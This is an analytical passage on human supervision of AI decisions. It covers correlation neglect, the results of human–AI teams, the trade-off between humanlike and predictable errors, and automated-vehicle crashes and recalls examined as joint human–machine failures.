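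Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out when this mistake makes advice harmful. In their model, a person and an AI each see some of the clues about an unknown number, such as a patient's blood pressure next week. The overlap, λ (lambda), is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how good the AI is, but combines its estimate with their own as if λ were zero. The expected squared error of the result is:

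error = 1/T + 2λA/T², where T = 1 + H + A

H and A are the amounts of information the person and the AI have, on a scale where 1 is the amount anyone has before seeing any clues. The second term is the penalty for overlap.

Suppose a person has 50 clues, enough to halve the expected error from 1 to 0.5 (so H is 1), and these include 60% of the AI's clues.

| AI's clues | Person alone | AI alone | Person with the AI | Best choice |
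|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (6 shared) | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | Person alone |
| 50 (30 shared) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | Person with the AI |
| 75 (45 shared) | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | AI alone |

The weak AI adds four new clues, but the person also counts the other six twice, which hurts accuracy more than the new clues help. When the AI is as good as the person, its new information outweighs the double-counting, and the pair is more accurate than either alone. With the strongest AI, the person would do better to copy its answer than to combine it with their own. For this person, advice reduces accuracy until the AI has about 20 clues, and relying on the AI alone becomes the best choice at about 61.

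If the person already has less than half of the AI's clues, the advice improves the person's estimate, however weak the AI is. If the person has more than half, weak advice makes the estimate worse. Above a higher limit (75% for this person), the pair is never the best choice, so the person should decide alone until the AI becomes the better of the two, and the AI should decide alone after that.

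In the model, seeing the AI's answer can harm only people who don't take full account of the overlap. Amin and colleagues also argue that if an AI keeps drawing on the same kinds of source, the overlap will stay roughly constant as it improves. A better AI would have more clues that are new to the person and more shared ones, in the same proportion. If people never learned to allow for the shared clues, using the AI alone would eventually be the best choice in every field with some overlap.

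The model assumes that people give the AI's estimate its full weight, but the dot experiments suggest that they often give it less. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, adapted the model to yes-or-no decisions and added a trust factor, which multiplies the weight of the AI's evidence. A person who neglects correlation can lose accuracy by seeing a weak AI's answer when:

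λ > 1 − trust/2

At full trust (1), this happens above an overlap of one half, as before. At half trust, it happens only above three quarters, because someone who gives the AI less weight also gives less weight to the evidence they count twice. But low trust does harm when the AI is strong. With an overlap of one half, the AI alone beats a fully trusting person when it has 1.62 times as much evidence as the person, but it needs only 1.41 times as much to beat someone with half trust. A supervisor can therefore be right to distrust a weak AI that mostly repeats what they know, but the same distrust can be a mistake when the AI is strong.

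Kong and colleagues compared the model with data from an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. As in the face-matching study by Hua's group, the workers answered first and then saw an AI's answer. Over 2,199 cases, their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers who saw answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. Workers who saw answers from the weaker Llama-3.1-8b scored 79.5%, about the same as the 78.7% it scored alone.

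Correlation neglect explains little of the loss in this experiment. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, far too low for double-counting to make the advice harmful. Workers did not ignore the overlap completely, but the data did not show how much of it they allowed for. They lost more accuracy by giving the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they adopted its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that used their stated confidence and GPT-4o's record on each question adopted it 92% of the time and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

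The same rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for workers paired with Llama. Kong and colleagues think this is because the workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule could not. A supervisor with access to an AI's reasoning may thus have useful information that a confidence score leaves out. (In the study by Shi's group, though, the AI's justifications may have misled the raters.)

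A person who can't tell which of an AI's answers are wrong will follow some wrong ones and reject some right ones. One experiment can therefore find too little trust and another too much agreement with wrong answers without contradiction. Trusting the AI more would only help the person reject fewer right answers, and trusting it less would only help them follow fewer wrong ones. To reduce both mistakes, the person has to get better at recognising the AI's errors.

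### When the pair beats both of its members

The results of experiments so far may be unusually discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

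On average, people working with an AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.27 in tasks that required a choice between fixed options, as most supervision does. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the combination did 0.19 better, but there were few such results, so the gain could be due to chance.

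The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. On average, the pair beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and others that used the same design for different tasks.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with the AI |
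|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If the errors were independent, a person who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would score about 95% on the birds and 88% on the reviews. The people identifying birds came fairly close to that limit, while those judging reviews made the AI's results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. The models of correlation neglect could also explain the results, since they too predict that the AI alone outperforms the person and AI together once it is sufficiently better than the person. The meta-analysis can't show which explanation is right because it didn't compare how much evidence people and AIs shared.

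Designers often show an explanation or a confidence level to help people judge an AI's answer, but neither made a significant difference on average. Seeing how strong the aid's evidence was also had no measurable benefit for people in the dot experiments.

Results varied greatly between experiments, and the tasks researchers chose may differ from practical uses of AI. All the experiments also date from before mid-2023. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so there are probably now more tasks at which the AI is better than people, and on such tasks a human reviewer tends to lower accuracy. However, the averages combine familiar and novel inputs, and people may still judge the novel ones better than the AI does. If so, a reviewer could improve accuracy by overriding the AI only on novel inputs, but would have to recognise which inputs are novel.

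## Is an AI that errs like a person easier to supervise?

To override an AI only on the inputs it handles badly, a reviewer has to know which inputs those are. That would be easier if the AI failed where people fail, because people already have a fair sense of what is hard for people. For example, a driver can see that fog makes the road hard to read. If the car's camera system struggles in the same fog, the driver knows when to watch closely without any training. That knowledge would still apply after a software update, as long as the new version also failed in human ways.

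But the driver also sees less well in fog. If the camera misses a grey lorry because it hardly stands out from the road, a driver who is watching closely may miss it too, and may take the car's steady speed as confirmation that the road is clear. When an AI errs like a person, its supervisor knows where to look for errors, but the supervisor's own judgement is least reliable in those same places.

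### Predictability and correlation

Suppose one AI makes the kinds of errors a person would make, and another makes strange ones. The supervisor can guess where the humanlike AI will go wrong but often makes the same mistake. The strange errors are obvious to anyone who looks, but the supervisor seldom knows when to look. If the supervisor can correct every recognised error in time, the two AIs are equally easy to supervise.

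| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the supervisor checks | 90% | 30% |
| Checked errors the supervisor recognises | 30% | 90% |
| Rescue rate | 27% | 27% |
| Rescue rate if the supervisor checked every error | 30% | 90% |

The last row shows why the tie is misleading. Telling the supervisor where B fails could more than triple the rescue rate, while telling them where A fails would add at most three percentage points. A larger gain for A would require a supervisor who detects something A does not.

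Error correlation and predictability are separate properties. Error correlation describes whether the supervisor would also get wrong the cases that the AI gets wrong. With the error rates used earlier (10% for the AI and 20% for the supervisor), recognition rates of 30% for A and 90% for B correspond to error correlations (φ) of about 0.42 and −0.08. Predictability is how well the supervisor can tell, before judging a case, that the AI is likely to get it wrong, which φ does not measure. The image experiments described earlier suggest examples of all four combinations of high or low error correlation with high or low predictability.

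| | The supervisor can foresee the error | The supervisor can't foresee the error |
|---|---|---|
| **People often make it too** | Pictures with very low contrast | Mildly distorted pictures that suggest the same wrong label to people and models |
| **People rarely make it** | Rotated objects, which people recognise if they have time | Slightly scrambled pixels, which can hurt a model although the picture looks almost normal |

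The best AI to supervise would be in the bottom left cell. Human-like errors are one way to make an AI predictable, but they have a serious drawback, because they usually correlate with the errors of the people supervising it.

### Trust after easy mistakes

People seem to assume at first that problems they find hard will also be hard for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They used 414 school mathematics problems on which GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, outperformed people overall (82% correct against 67%), but its accuracy was no higher on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on the hard ones, though their estimates fell with difficulty about half as steeply as other participants' estimates for a human. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail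 an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one.

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson showed that this kind of inference can make people worse at a detection task. Participants looked for targets with an automated aid that missed some on either easy or difficult trials. People who had seen the aid miss easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help. They also reported targets more readily and performed worse overall. In a second experiment, false alarms on easy trials did similar harm. The researchers recommended telling operators specifically what an aid can't do, so that they could judge when it was more accurate than they were.

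People can also make the opposite mistake. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw the result each time. Humans were better at the easy problems (78% against the AI's 66%) and the AI was far better at the hard ones (66% against 23%). By the end, 34% of participants gave every problem to the AI, apparently because they assumed that anything good at hard problems must be good at easy ones. On an equal mix of easy and hard problems, that would score 66%, compared with 72% for giving the easy ones to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

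The figure of 34% comes from a version in which the AI had a name and typed out its answers. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", only 15% gave it everything, and the share choosing the best division rose from 55% to 73%. So part of the trouble with strange errors may come from presenting an AI as though it were a person. Changing the presentation is easier than changing the errors, and it doesn't affect how strongly the AI's errors correlate with the supervisor's.

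Outside the laboratory, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were useless, but only some misunderstood the question in a way a person might. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might make a humanlike mistake and discuss where to fit the seat, or make a stranger one and recommend baby food. Trust fell 75% more after the stranger mistakes, and 39% of the parents who saw them asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. This is a loss for a product that is usually right, but it is less clear whether it is bad for supervision, since a person who has stopped trusting an AI may at least check it.

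In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find the same aversion to easy mistakes but mostly did not. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, which was not a significant difference.

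Easy errors did lower people's opinion of AI's usefulness on a questionnaire, and when the tool had failed five times, they lowered bids among participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI. We also can't tell from an average bid whether people learned to avoid the tool on the particular diagrams it had failed, as a supervisor would need to. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the pattern was easy to spot. They distinguish how well an AI's abilities match a user's expectations from how clearly the user understands those abilities. Their example is a calculator, which has abilities nothing like a person's, though people know when to use one.

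### Advice from similar and dissimilar aids

The most direct test of human-like errors held accuracy constant and varied only which answers were wrong. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) first asked 305 people to judge 50 cases in one of three tasks: whether a person in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater wanted to meet their date again. They then built artificial aids by reversing some of the correct answers. Similar aids erred on cases most people got wrong, dissimilar aids erred on cases most people got right, and a third kind erred at random.

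Another 596 people judged 25 cases with feedback, to become familiar with their aid, and then 25 more for money. They answered each case twice, once before and once after seeing the aid's advice.

| | Similar aid | Dissimilar aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid disagreed with the person's first answer | 26% | 57% |
| Person switched after a disagreement | 43% | 26% |
| Person switched to the aid's answer, all cases | 11% | 15% |

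People rated the similar aid as more predictable, more useful and about 6 percentage points more accurate, although the two aids were equally accurate. The experiment measured how predictable people thought the similar aid was, but did not test whether they could predict it better.

The most important cases for supervision are those where the person was right and the aid was wrong. The study's fitted model implies that people then abandoned their correct answer 34% of the time with the similar aid and 12% with the dissimilar one. When the aid was right and they were wrong, they switched 47% of the time with the similar aid and 36% with the dissimilar one. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues saw no evidence that similarity affects how well people tell good advice from bad, but these figures suggest that people did so better with the dissimilar aid (a d′ of about 0.8, against 0.3). A likely reason is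 that the dissimilar aid's bad advice concerned easy cases, about which people were already sure.

The dissimilar aid therefore gave people more errors they could catch, and they kept their own answer more often when it was right. Their final accuracy was slightly higher with this aid, though the difference was only borderline significant, and perhaps it should have been much higher. Suppose a person and an aid are each right on 70% of cases. If they err on entirely different cases, someone choosing between their answers could score anywhere from 40%, by always choosing wrongly, to 100%, by always choosing correctly. If they err on the same cases, the score is 70% either way. So a similar aid limits both the harm a poor supervisor can do and the good a skilled one can do. People in the experiment came closer to the best possible score with the similar aid because that score was lower.

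These aids were extreme, and real systems would fall somewhere between them. The participants also received the machine's advice on questions that nobody answers very accurately. A driver who sees the car heading for a lorry has much better evidence that something is wrong than they had.

### Learning where an AI fails

A supervisor can learn to predict strange errors by learning the AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, studied this with an online game. Objects moved along a production line, and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. Players could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that worked out the correct answer but paid nothing. The rule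 for defects was random, so players had no opinion about the objects and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed. Error correlation played no part, so the game isolates the effect of predictability unusually well.

In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle. One player learned to reject small red circles but lost money on small blue ones, and made most of their mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before working out that colour was irrelevant. People don't find small circles especially hard to judge, so this error was unlike a human one, but the player still learned to predict it.

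Learning was harder when the boundary needed two rules instead of one, and generally when objects had more features. It also depended on how consistently Marvin failed. If Marvin was sometimes right about objects that fitted the rule but never wrong about the others, players kept improving. If it failed on 85% of objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, they hardly improved, and only about half chose the better action. The payments may explain some of this, since accepting an answer outside the rule was worth only one cent on average in that case. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, so the results may overstate how well ordinary users would do.

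An update can suddenly invalidate what a supervisor has learned about an AI's errors. Bansal and colleagues describe a companion study in which an update made an AI more accurate but the human–AI team worse, because the new version failed on cases where people had learned to trust it. Suppose an AI fails on 10% of cases, all small circles, and its supervisor checks every small circle and catches every error. An update cuts the failures to 5%, but they are now large squares. Until the supervisor notices the change, the share of all cases with an uncaught error rises from zero to 5%. Cars that receive software updates overnight have the same problem. Bansal and colleagues recommend training each new version to avoid errors on cases the old version got right.

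People who understand a strange failure can sometimes prevent it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a strategy game in which researchers deliberately gave the AI odd weaknesses. For example, its soldiers stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this lured the enemies elsewhere. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one that is hard to predict.

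Real perception systems seldom fail by such simple rules. Han and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people got better with practice at judging a speech translator, but mainly by noticing errors on the surface of the text, which would not help with a fluent but wrong translation. Developers can also study an AI's errors themselves and tell users what they find. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. The text judgements that Shi and colleagues collected show that such groups can exist even when an AI's errors look scattered. People were relatively often right where the model was wrong on items about deceptive AI, while the model had the advantage on items about bias and fairness. A supervisor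 who knew this could spend more time on the items about deceptive AI.

Novel stimuli are the hard case for all of these methods. Players learned about small circles by seeing them, and a developer can describe only the failures that testing has found. A supervisor facing something new to everybody has no record to consult, and will probably assume that what is hard for a person is hard for the AI. That guess is good if the AI errs like a person, but it can be dangerous otherwise. An overturned lorry on a clear morning looks easy to a person, so the supervisor may not expect the AI to miss it. This is the best argument for human-like errors, but it applies to the same inputs on which a supervisor most needs an AI that doesn't share human mistakes.

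### Making machine vision more human-like

Vision models often represent images as similar when a person would not. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) presents AligNet, a method that trains models further so that they organise objects more as people do. This training improved the accuracy of every model tested on four sets of images that differ from the training data and on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often mislabel.

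Google DeepMind (2025), announcing the version published in *Nature*, called the work a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems". DeepMind researcher Andrew Lampinen told the Max Planck Society that the models' representations become more human-like "and therefore more interpretable". This view has some merit, because a model that groups cars with lorries may at least confuse them with each other rather than with the sky, and a self-driving car would brake for either.

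Better accuracy on unfamiliar images is useful regardless of who supervises, but it isn't evidence that the supervisor will catch more of the remaining errors. Plausible errors may be harder to notice than absurd ones. And if alignment increases the correlation between the AI's errors and the supervisor's, supervision becomes less useful because the supervisor is a less independent check.

In the earlier example, an AI wrong on 10% of novel items and a supervisor wrong on 20% are both wrong on the same 2% of items if their errors are independent. Suppose alignment cuts the AI's error rate to 8% but raises φ from 0 to 0.2. Both are then wrong on the same 3.8% of items, so the errors that nobody can catch nearly double even though the AI has improved. To get back to 2% at that φ, the AI's error rate would have to fall to about 3%.

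The aligned AI is still the better choice if the supervisor checks less than about 53% of each AI's errors (ignoring correct outputs that the supervisor spoils). With no checking, it is better because its error rate is 8% rather than 10%. If the supervisor checks every error, the unaligned AI is better. The aligned AI therefore suits a driver who looks up occasionally better than a radiologist who reads every scan. However, alignment could also make errors easier to foresee, so that the supervisor checks more of them, which would shift the balance back toward the aligned AI.

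No one knows yet whether φ would rise this much. In the 2020 image experiments, training a network to rely more on shape raised its error consistency with people, but partly by making it more accurate on the test. AligNet changes which objects a model treats as similar, and a model could judge similarity as people do but still fail on different images than they do. Measuring error consistency on the same images before and after AligNet training would do much to settle the dispute.

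*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) considers a decision aid that should match a person's decisions on some cases and be accurate on others, where the person needs help. It proves that a single model can't do both jobs as well as possible if the best models for the two jobs differ and the person sometimes errs. A small gain in agreement can also bring a disproportionate loss of useful differences between the model and the person. The proof covers a simple kind of statistical model, so it doesn't transfer directly to a car's cameras. The paper proposes combining two specialised models instead of using one for both jobs.

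## What do automated-vehicle incidents show about joint failure?

The experiments described so far gave people and machines the same items and scored every answer. Nobody scores drives on public roads that way, but after a serious crash investigators can sometimes establish what the car's software detected, what the person responsible for it was doing, and when. That is often enough to place the incident in a cell of the joint-outcome table, although they can only estimate what a supervisor who was looking elsewhere would have judged.

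### Errors an attentive person would probably have caught

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. As described earlier, the software kept relabelling her and did not predict her path in time. In the driver's seat was an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The crash is unusually well documented. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) presents the software's records alongside video from a camera facing the operator.

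| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision; holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
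| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert; plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |
| 0.7 after impact | Disengaged | Brakes |

Police tested the view four days later, at the same time of night. One officer, dressed like the pedestrian and holding a bicycle, stood on the pedestrian's likely path while another drove the same car towards the spot. The driver could see the standing officer from 637 feet (194 metres) away, which the car would have covered in almost ten seconds at its speed before the crash. The test made the pedestrian easier to spot, because the driver was going at 5 mph and knew that somebody was there. But the NTSB also found that the operator would have had a clear view of the pedestrian when the radar first detected her, about 107 metres ahead. If the operator had started to respond then,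 and had taken 2.72 seconds, the average in takeover experiments, the car would have had about 53 metres left. Police measurements of the brakes and the road imply that it could have stopped in about 22 metres.

People were also unlikely to share the software's error. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and their training had taught them to watch for them. The crash would therefore belong in the cell where only the human is right, except that the operator never made a judgement.

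She had looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the car's route, but the tablet's records show no input from her at that time. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

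Uber's engineers had made the car more dependent on its operator than its perception errors alone required. They worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so when avoiding a collision required braking beyond a set limit, the software delayed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to take over. It did not alert her when that second began. If braking within the limit still could not prevent the collision after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because its designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

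In signal detection terms, Uber gave the software a strict criterion for emergency braking and relied on the operator to catch the misses. This can be reasonable if the operator is watching, but Uber didn't alert her when a miss might be happening.

The car also came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, which were inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Volvo's systems would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. When the simulated driver didn't respond, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

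A driverless Cruise car in San Francisco made a different kind of error on 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the car's path. The engineering firm Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). After hitting her, the car misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over. It dragged her 20 feet, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, and she survived with injuries.

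The car had enough information to stop. Carrier Management (2024), citing the same analysis, reports that her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. It also had the car's position wrong and did not register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have realised that the car had hit something, and would not have driven on without checking. This is probably right, because a person does not need to identify what they have hit before stopping to look. But nobody was at the wheel, so the conclusion is about a hypothetical driver, and the one driver known to have hit the woman that night drove away.

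Two driverless Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix in December 2023, a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes. Waymo said its software had mispredicted the pickup's path because the pickup and the tow truck were pointing in different directions. A person following them would probably have seen that the tow truck was pulling the pickup and expected both to go the same way. The second collision shows how copies of a program can repeat an error, and neither car had a supervisor on board to intervene.

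### Crashes where the supervisor's part is unclear

In May 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into 16 crashes of cars operated by Avride, which offers robotaxi rides in Dallas. In all 16, the automation was driving and an operator was in the driver's seat. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes videos in which the cars change lanes into nearby vehicles, fail to slow for stopped or slow-moving ones, and strike stationary objects that partly block the lane. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury.

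An operator can be present without seeing the danger, and NHTSA's summary covers what the cars did but not where the operators were looking. The type of crash gives some indication of what the operator saw. When a car swerves into the next lane, an operator may recognise the error at once and still have no time to correct it. A stationary object is usually visible for longer, so it is more likely that the operator failed to look or believed the car was about to brake.

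Avride recalled the software of 223 vehicles in August 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company acknowledges that its cars could move sideways too suddenly for operators to prevent a collision. At least some of its failures therefore occurred at the last step of a rescue, when the operator must act in time. The recall covers only these sideways movements, while the investigation also covers cars that failed to stop for things ahead of them.

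Avride had already restricted the movements in software updates between January and April. It then added a collision warning for the operator. According to the recall report, the fault was that the software could carry out inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence", so a warning triggered by low confidence would not have gone off. A useful warning would need a separate sign of danger, such as the measured distance to the car alongside.

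Two crashes of Ford cars with partial driving automation look more like joint errors. In Philadelphia, a Ford hit two stationary vehicles in the left lane of a motorway and killed both drivers. In San Antonio, the crash killed the driver of a Honda. The NTSB found no braking or steering by the driver or the system just before either crash. But the Ford drivers may not have been looking at the road, which is different from misjudging it, and the NTSB lists alcohol-impaired driving among the safety issues in these investigations.

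Some scenes would be hard for any driver, human or automated. In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica, California, ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, and a Waymo car with no operator aboard hit the child. The car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, according to the NTSB, and the child reported minor injuries. A human driver would have had much the same blocked view.

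But a careful driver who knew what the end of a school run looks like might have slowed down ten seconds before the child appeared. NHTSA notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, all of which suggest that a child might run out. Once the child appeared, a person might have done no better than the car, so whether this was a joint error depends on whether we also count the choice of speed beforehand.

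### School buses and a wrong answer from a person

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, but Waymo cars have repeatedly failed to stay stopped. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after a media report of a Waymo car passing a bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*).

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars have a rule to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped or slowed for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with this behaviour and no collisions, and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles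 by 17 November.

The car could recognise the school bus and still do the wrong thing. A Waymo recall in May 2026 involved a similar error. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a higher-speed road might detect a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross, and slow down without stopping. Experiments that measure error correlation only by comparing people's and machines' labels would miss both errors, because they would count the machine as right.

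According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a person contributed to a later incident in Austin. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

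The Waymo car contacted a remote assistance agent in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another vehicle passed the bus. The agent answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The vehicle behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

This incident belongs in the table cell where only the AI is right. The car had correctly stopped, and a human agent's answer then led it to commit a violation. The fit is imperfect because the car sent the agent a question and so had not settled on an answer. Its designers had also let the agent's one-word reply outweigh whatever the cameras were still recording. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not describe what the agent could see.

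The incident is also a hard case for the definition of remote assistance as advice that excludes immediate safety-critical intervention. Formally, the agent only answered a question, but the answer determined whether a car drove past children boarding the bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the 2025 software fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had counted happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo responded that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

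In the January incident, which happened after the fix, the car drove on after a person gave a wrong answer. If other incidents had the same cause, better software for judging whether the car is blocking a bus would not have prevented them. The timing therefore does not prove that the fix failed at what it was meant to do. One documented case cannot show how common this cause is.

### Human and automated crash types

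Five other vehicles also passed the school bus in Austin, so failing to stop is not unique to automated vehicles. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers in such situations. But the safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'.

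The two statements partly concern different periods, since Koopman described the whole record and Waymo described its performance after the update. To settle the matter, someone would have to count how often each kind of driver meets a stopped school bus, as well as how often it passes one. School buses are unusually well suited to this because they can carry cameras, as the bus in Austin did, that capture vehicles failing to stop, whether a person or software is driving. Researchers could compare human drivers and automated vehicles in the same scenes if they also had records of the vehicles that did stop.

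NHTSA requires companies to report certain collisions of automated vehicles. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analyses 1,493 of these collisions from July 2021 to June 2025. All the automated vehicles had been driving themselves at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Among the 1,437 crashes of light vehicles, 31% were rear-end collisions and 21% were sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. The counts below separate crashes by who was in control at the moment of impact.

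| | No safety driver | Safety driver aboard, automation driving | Safety driver had taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end: another vehicle hit the automated car | 256 | 156 | 15 |
| Rear-end: the automated car hit the vehicle ahead | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Sideswipe: another vehicle hit the automated car | 234 | 29 | 16 |
| Sideswipe: the automated car hit another vehicle | 8 | 1 | 8 |

If people drove every car, human drivers would strike and be struck equally often in two-vehicle rear-end crashes. Automated cars without a safety driver were the striking vehicle in only 6 of 262 such crashes, or about 2%. People were presumably driving most of the vehicles that hit them. Automated cars seem to reliably keep a safe distance and notice that the car in front has stopped, which people sometimes fail to do.

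This comparison does not show that the human drivers were always to blame. The automated car was stationary in about 60% of the crashes that happened while the automation was driving. Many of those stops were at red lights or in traffic jams, but a car that stops unexpectedly can also surprise the driver behind it. The figures don't include mileage, so they describe the mix of crashes but not how often people or automated cars crash. NHTSA presents them as descriptive statistics and makes no claim about safety.

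Automated cars' own errors are easier to see in forward collisions with something other than moving traffic, which made up 10% of the total. In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), 106 of these crashes happened without a safety driver. Of those, 17% involved debris on the road, 13% a speed bump or another impact under the car, 12% a chain, cable or rope, and 10% an automatic gate arm. One car drove into a chain hanging across part of a car park. In another crash, debris lodged in a wheel well and caught fire.

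These objects are low or thin, and none is a vehicle or a person, so they may be harder for software that has learned mainly about road users. People hit them too, but there are no comparable figures for human drivers. A driver who scrapes a chain in a car park is unlikely to report it to a federal regulator, whereas a company operating an automated car may have to.

In another 21 forward collisions, a safety driver was aboard and the automation was still in control. Of the incidents in the data, these come closest to joint failures of detection. But a third of them were with debris, and a driver might have seen a small piece and decided that hitting it was safer than swerving.

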